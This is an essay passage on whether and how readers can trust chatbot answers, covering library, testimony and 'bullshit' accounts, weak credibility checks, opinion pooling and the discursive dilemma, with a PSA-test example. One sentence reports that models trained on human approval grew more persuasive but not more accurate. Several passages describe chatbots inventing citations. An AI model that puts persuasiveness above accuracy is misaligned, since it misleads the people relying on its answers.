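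Farrell and Shalizi's group wrote in March 2025 that AI systems were still very far from the human ability to build and revise models of the world. The mathematical results of 2026 make it harder to argue that AI systems only pass on and rearrange what people have already found, but they don't settle whether these systems are still very far from that human ability.

Farrell and colleagues also attribute hallucinations to models having "no conception of truth and falsity". Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, reaches a similar conclusion from the study of how people learn. Collins argues that knowledge belongs to societies more than to individuals, and that small children learn a moral code, including the difference between truth and lies, mainly from their families. A model learns language without that upbringing, and its developers try to add morals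 afterwards. When Collins asked ChatGPT about Collins's career, it listed six books, including one that apparently didn't exist and two whose titles it had adapted from other authors' books.

If every model lacks a conception of truth, that can't explain why hallucination rates in late 2026 were 4% for one leading model and 59% for another. A thermometer has no conception of temperature, but people rely on it because its reading changes when the temperature does. For a reader, whether a model's answers would change if the facts were different matters more than whether it has a conception of truth.

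### A library that invents names

Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, compares models to the card catalogues that once helped readers find books. Both connect people with what others have written, and Shalizi thinks fearing that a model will become an uncontrollable agent makes as little sense as having nightmares about a catalogue.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this kind of view bibliotechnism and examine whether it can explain how a model's text has meaning. A photocopied page about Shakespeare has derivative meaning, because it refers to the poet only because whoever wrote the original was referring to him. A model's text is harder to explain this way because models write sentences nobody has written before.

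Lederman and Mahowald first defend the library view by considering simpler programs. One draws single words at random from a collection of texts and happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". They judge that each word keeps its meaning but the sentence has none, like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of writing. Another program takes a sentence that a person wrote and replaces the name in it. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program has kept the structure of the original. A language model also preserves what makes its training text intelligible, since it would presumably produce gibberish if it had learned from gibberish. The new sentences it produces can therefore have derivative meaning too.

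This defence supports only a weak form of the source claim. The sentence about Obama gets all of its meaning from people, although probably nobody has ever believed it. Showing that people supplied an answer's meaning therefore doesn't show that the answer expresses anyone's judgement.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise the harder problem of names that a model invents itself. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts using the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text if nobody had used it for him. In a second task, a model would draw a new picture with keyboard characters and name its parts, so that the things named would also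 be new. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage this, but left systematic tests to others.

A defender of the library view has to find a person whose intentions give the new name its reference. Annotators are one candidate, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without human feedback could do the task almost as well. The developers are another, but they might have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, with no intention that it refer to anything. The user who wrote the prompt is a third, but a program that produces prompts at random could replace the user. Lederman and Mahowald find the reader the most promising candidate, but a reader can also make sense of marks in the sand, so the defender needs some way to distinguish the model's text from those marks.

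A simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism, a disputed theory in the philosophy of mind, holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives this theory some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs. Shalizi rejects such explanations, holding that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent.

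If models have beliefs, some of their answers might express those beliefs instead of passing on what others wrote. A reader would then have to judge the model as well as its sources, as they would with a librarian who offers an opinion. The answers wouldn't be more reliable for expressing beliefs, since people's beliefs are often wrong too.

### A witness, or a spokesman for many

People learn much of what they know from testimony, the philosophical term for what others tell them. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, gives the example of hearing that the main road is closed, first from a truthful friend and then from a new neighbour. On one prominent view, a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, and here the listener has them only for the friend. Elizabeth Fricker, who defends this view, suggests looking for the best explanation of why the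 speaker made the claim. If the best explanation is that the speaker is sincere and knows the subject, the listener can believe the claim.

This test is hard to apply to a chatbot. A chatbot might tell a user to see a doctor because doctors recommend it, because annotators liked that answer or because of a company's policy on medical questions. Each explanation gives the user a different reason to follow the advice, and the user usually can't tell which is right.

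A more basic objection is that testimony needs a speaker. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that trusting a person's word presupposes knowledge and sincerity. Sincerity makes sense only where a speaker could believe one thing and say another, and Magnus holds that chatbots don't have beliefs in the usual sense. Some philosophers therefore call their output quasi-testimony. Magnus notes that people can still reasonably trust a source without a speaker, such as a shop's website that lists an item as out of stock. But they have reasons to think that such websites are usually right.

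It is hard to avoid the objection by treating the chatbot as a spokesman for the people it learned from, because a urologist whose article helped to train it never approved its answers to a man of sixty. Readers can learn from a committee's report what the committee found, even if the secretary who typed it has no opinion, but the committee's members normally approve the report and can correct it.

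The company could accept responsibility for the model's answers, as a newspaper does for an unsigned article. Users could then hold the company to account, but the answers would be the company's testimony rather than the crowd's. If the company doesn't accept responsibility, it might present its own choices as those of many people, as Coyne warns about annotation.

DuVall argues that models can be credible experts in limited circumstances, but that we aren't justified in believing them on their word alone, as we might be with an ordinary speaker. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that a model can reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but doesn't understand the justification. Users who rely on it may get correct answers while losing the habit of asking why they are correct. If many people lost that habit, fewer would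 be able to notice errors, including errors in the text that later models learn from.

### Is a model indifferent to truth?

In 2024 the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied Harry Frankfurt's theory of bullshit to ChatGPT. Wyatt's *Output first* explains that, for Frankfurt, bullshitters don't care whether what they assert is true and try to hide this indifference. Hicks and his co-authors call bullshit "soft" when those producing it are indifferent to the truth but don't try to mislead people about that, and "hard" when they do try. They argue that language models produce at least the soft kind. Their charge covers true answers as well as false ones, because it is about how models produce answers.

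Gunkel and Coghlan replied in 2025 that models tuned for accuracy appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. They also object that the charge of bullshit applies equally to good and bad answers, so it doesn't help a reader tell them apart. Wyatt illustrates this with one chatbot that lists five nonexistent articles and another that finds real flaws in a draft paper.

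Gunkel and Coghlan propose applying the word "bullshit" to faults in the output, such as falsehood, exaggeration or shallowness. Wyatt develops this by defining an assertion as bullshit if it is offered as a contribution to an inquiry but advances none of the inquiry's aims. For example, a waiter describes a dish to a tourist as "the Prince of the Seas" and then brings sardines in oil. The description is loosely true but doesn't help the tourist choose a meal.

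Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, explains how a model could track truth without understanding it. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps travellers find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" completes a true sentence. How well this works depends on the training data and later tuning. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that models can bullshit by answering factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that suitable safeguards can prevent this.

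A defender of the original charge can reply that being accurate isn't the same as caring about accuracy. A student who bluffs through a seminar by repeating what better-informed students say may often be right. This is a fair point about character, but someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know how closely it matches the facts, which varies with the model's training. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval became more persuasive but not more accurate, which comes close to what Frankfurt described, even though nobody intended it.

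A definition based on the model's output is useful for grading answers that someone has checked, but a reader can't use it to decide which answers to believe beforehand. For example, a reader may have to search for five articles before discovering that they don't exist.

### Why the usual checks fail

Readers often have no time to investigate a claim, so they rely on quicker checks. Magnus considers five and argues that each works badly for chatbots.

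Magnus denies that a chatbot can be an authority, because it models what people write and not the world they write about. A chatbot that learned chess from everything people have written about the game might suggest an illegal move or start an anecdote about the champion Bobby Fischer. One possible objection is an experiment in which a model trained only on records of the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot has also learned from the history of the game and from commentary on Shakespeare's *Othello*, and that any of this could affect its move.

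An expert style is another common sign of reliability. People who write like physicists usually know some physics, but a model can learn the style without the knowledge.

Readers can also rule out absurd answers by considering whether a claim is plausible. For example, ChatGPT once generated the claim that the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. But a plausible claim may still be a guess, and Magnus argues that readers can't reliably tell guesses from reports by how confident or hesitant a chatbot's wording is.

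Someone who knows part of a subject can test a source on that part before trusting it on the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, a word also used for the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The test works with people because their knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the tester's does. It can mislead with ChatGPT, which explained the much-discussed argument from inductive risk quite well but then gave terrible answers about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a related idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name. The earlier questions made matters worse, because without them ChatGPT had replied that it had no information about the thesis.

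Finally, a reader can compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, which fits the evidence on correlated errors. A reader who will consult traditional sources anyway may not need the chatbot.

Some of these arguments are weaker now than when Magnus tested ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. At least one leading model now declines to answer nearly all the factual questions it would get wrong, so when it does answer, that is some evidence that the answer is right. Repeating a question can expose some invented facts, and a proof checker can remove the need to trust the model that wrote a proof. None of this helps much with questions of value.

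### Does knowing that an answer is pooled help?

On the summary reading, a chatbot's answer reflects many people's judgements, which seems to be another reason to believe it. Magnus asks for a reason that readers can explain clearly, and this one is incomplete if they don't know who the people were or how much each person's judgement counted.

Take the invented figures from earlier, with 80% of patients who write about the PSA test in favour of it and 20% of clinicians. If training gives the patients' text a weight of w and the clinicians' text the rest, the pooled share in favour is

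0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w.

This is above one half only when w is. Even a reader who knew both groups' opinions exactly would not know which majority the chatbot's answer would express, because the company hasn't published w and rewording the question can change w. The reader also doesn't know whether the contributors were independent enough, or right often enough, for the jury theorem to support the answer.

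Market prices also don't show who contributed to them, but people still have good reasons to rely on many of them. These include a record of past prices and the money traders can make by correcting mistakes. A record of accuracy can likewise justify trusting a model on similar factual questions, even if nobody can list its sources. But that trust is then based mainly on the record, and pooling at best explains why the record is good.

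There is no such record for questions of value, so secrecy about the contributors matters more. Someone who wants to know what other people would accept needs to know which people, and how their views were distributed. Wikipedia also combines the work of many people, but readers can inspect an article's sources and edit history. Magnus adds that worries about Wikipedia faded partly because the site changed its policies to make misinformation harder to insert. It is less clear what a chatbot company could change to achieve the same result.

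### When the majority contradicts itself

Pooling judgements can go wrong even when everyone's weight is known and equal. Suppose three doctors agree that a man should have the PSA test if and only if it would lower his risk of dying and he could accept the side effects of treatment. They disagree about whether he meets these conditions.

| | The test would lower his risk of dying | He could accept the side effects | He should have the test |
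|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second doctor | Yes | No | No |
| Third doctor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each doctor's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is called the discursive dilemma. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting procedure can always avoid such results if it allows every consistent set of views, treats all voters equally, and decides every proposition by the same rule, using only voters' opinions on that proposition.

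A group can escape the dilemma by dropping one of these requirements. The man should have the test if the doctors vote only on the two conditions and work out the conclusion from those votes, but not if they vote only on the conclusion.

List and Pettit's result concerns groups of people. Extending it to language models is an inference that no one seems to have tested directly yet. Suppose an ideal model had learned from equal numbers of texts by each kind of doctor. If three users each asked it one of the three questions at a temperature near zero, they would get the answers yes, yes and no. At a temperature of 1, the chance of a yes would be two thirds for each condition and one third for the conclusion, so there would be a 48% chance that the three users' answers contradict one another.

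Within one conversation the contradiction could disappear, because each answer depends on what came before it. A model that had already said yes to both conditions would be continuing the kind of text that only the first doctor writes, so it would recommend the test. A model that writes out its reasoning might also recommend it, after accepting the majority view on each condition. If asked directly about the test, without reasoning first, the model would advise against it. The same three doctors' opinions would then lead to opposite recommendations, and the user would have no way of knowing that the recommendation depended on the order of the questions.

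Annotators usually record which answer they prefer but not what they think of each step in it, so nobody can use preference data to check whether the reasons in a chatbot's answer are the ones that led people to prefer its conclusion.

### What a reader should do with an answer

These positions lead to different advice, though not always explicitly. The table applies them to the chatbot's reply about the PSA test.

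| View of the model | What the man could do with the reply |
|---|---|
| A summary, like a price | Consider whose views it may leave out, and rely on it less if his case is unusual |
| A library | Use it to find what doctors and researchers have written, then read that |
| A witness | Believe it only with independent reasons to think the model reliable on this subject |
| Indifferent to truth | Treat every factual claim as unchecked, even if it sounds right |
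| A source to judge by its output | Check whether the reply helps him to decide, whatever process produced it |

The advice to rely less on a summary in unusual cases is hard to follow. Farrell and Shalizi's essay notes that a model may give no sign that a question is unlike most of its training text. A man with a rare genetic risk could get the standard advice in the usual confident tone.

Hila wants readers to understand the grounds for a claim where they can, and otherwise to keep assessing how reliable its source is. Hila also proposes that institutions set standards for using models and that some limits be legally binding. Farrell and colleagues make a similar point about older technologies. People campaigned for protections that readers and savers couldn't provide for themselves, which led to editors, peer review and libel laws for print, and deposit insurance for banking.

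The views differ most over a claim that the man has no time to check. Someone who sees the model as a reliable instrument could accept it provisionally, while Magnus would have him leave it aside unless he can explain why the model is a good source for it. The views differ less over arguments, because he can weigh an argument himself, whoever first thought of it. If the chatbot points out that he might regret treatment for a cancer that would never have troubled him, he can consider that without trusting the chatbot, whereas he would have to trust or look up a figure such as one man in a hundred suffering some harm.
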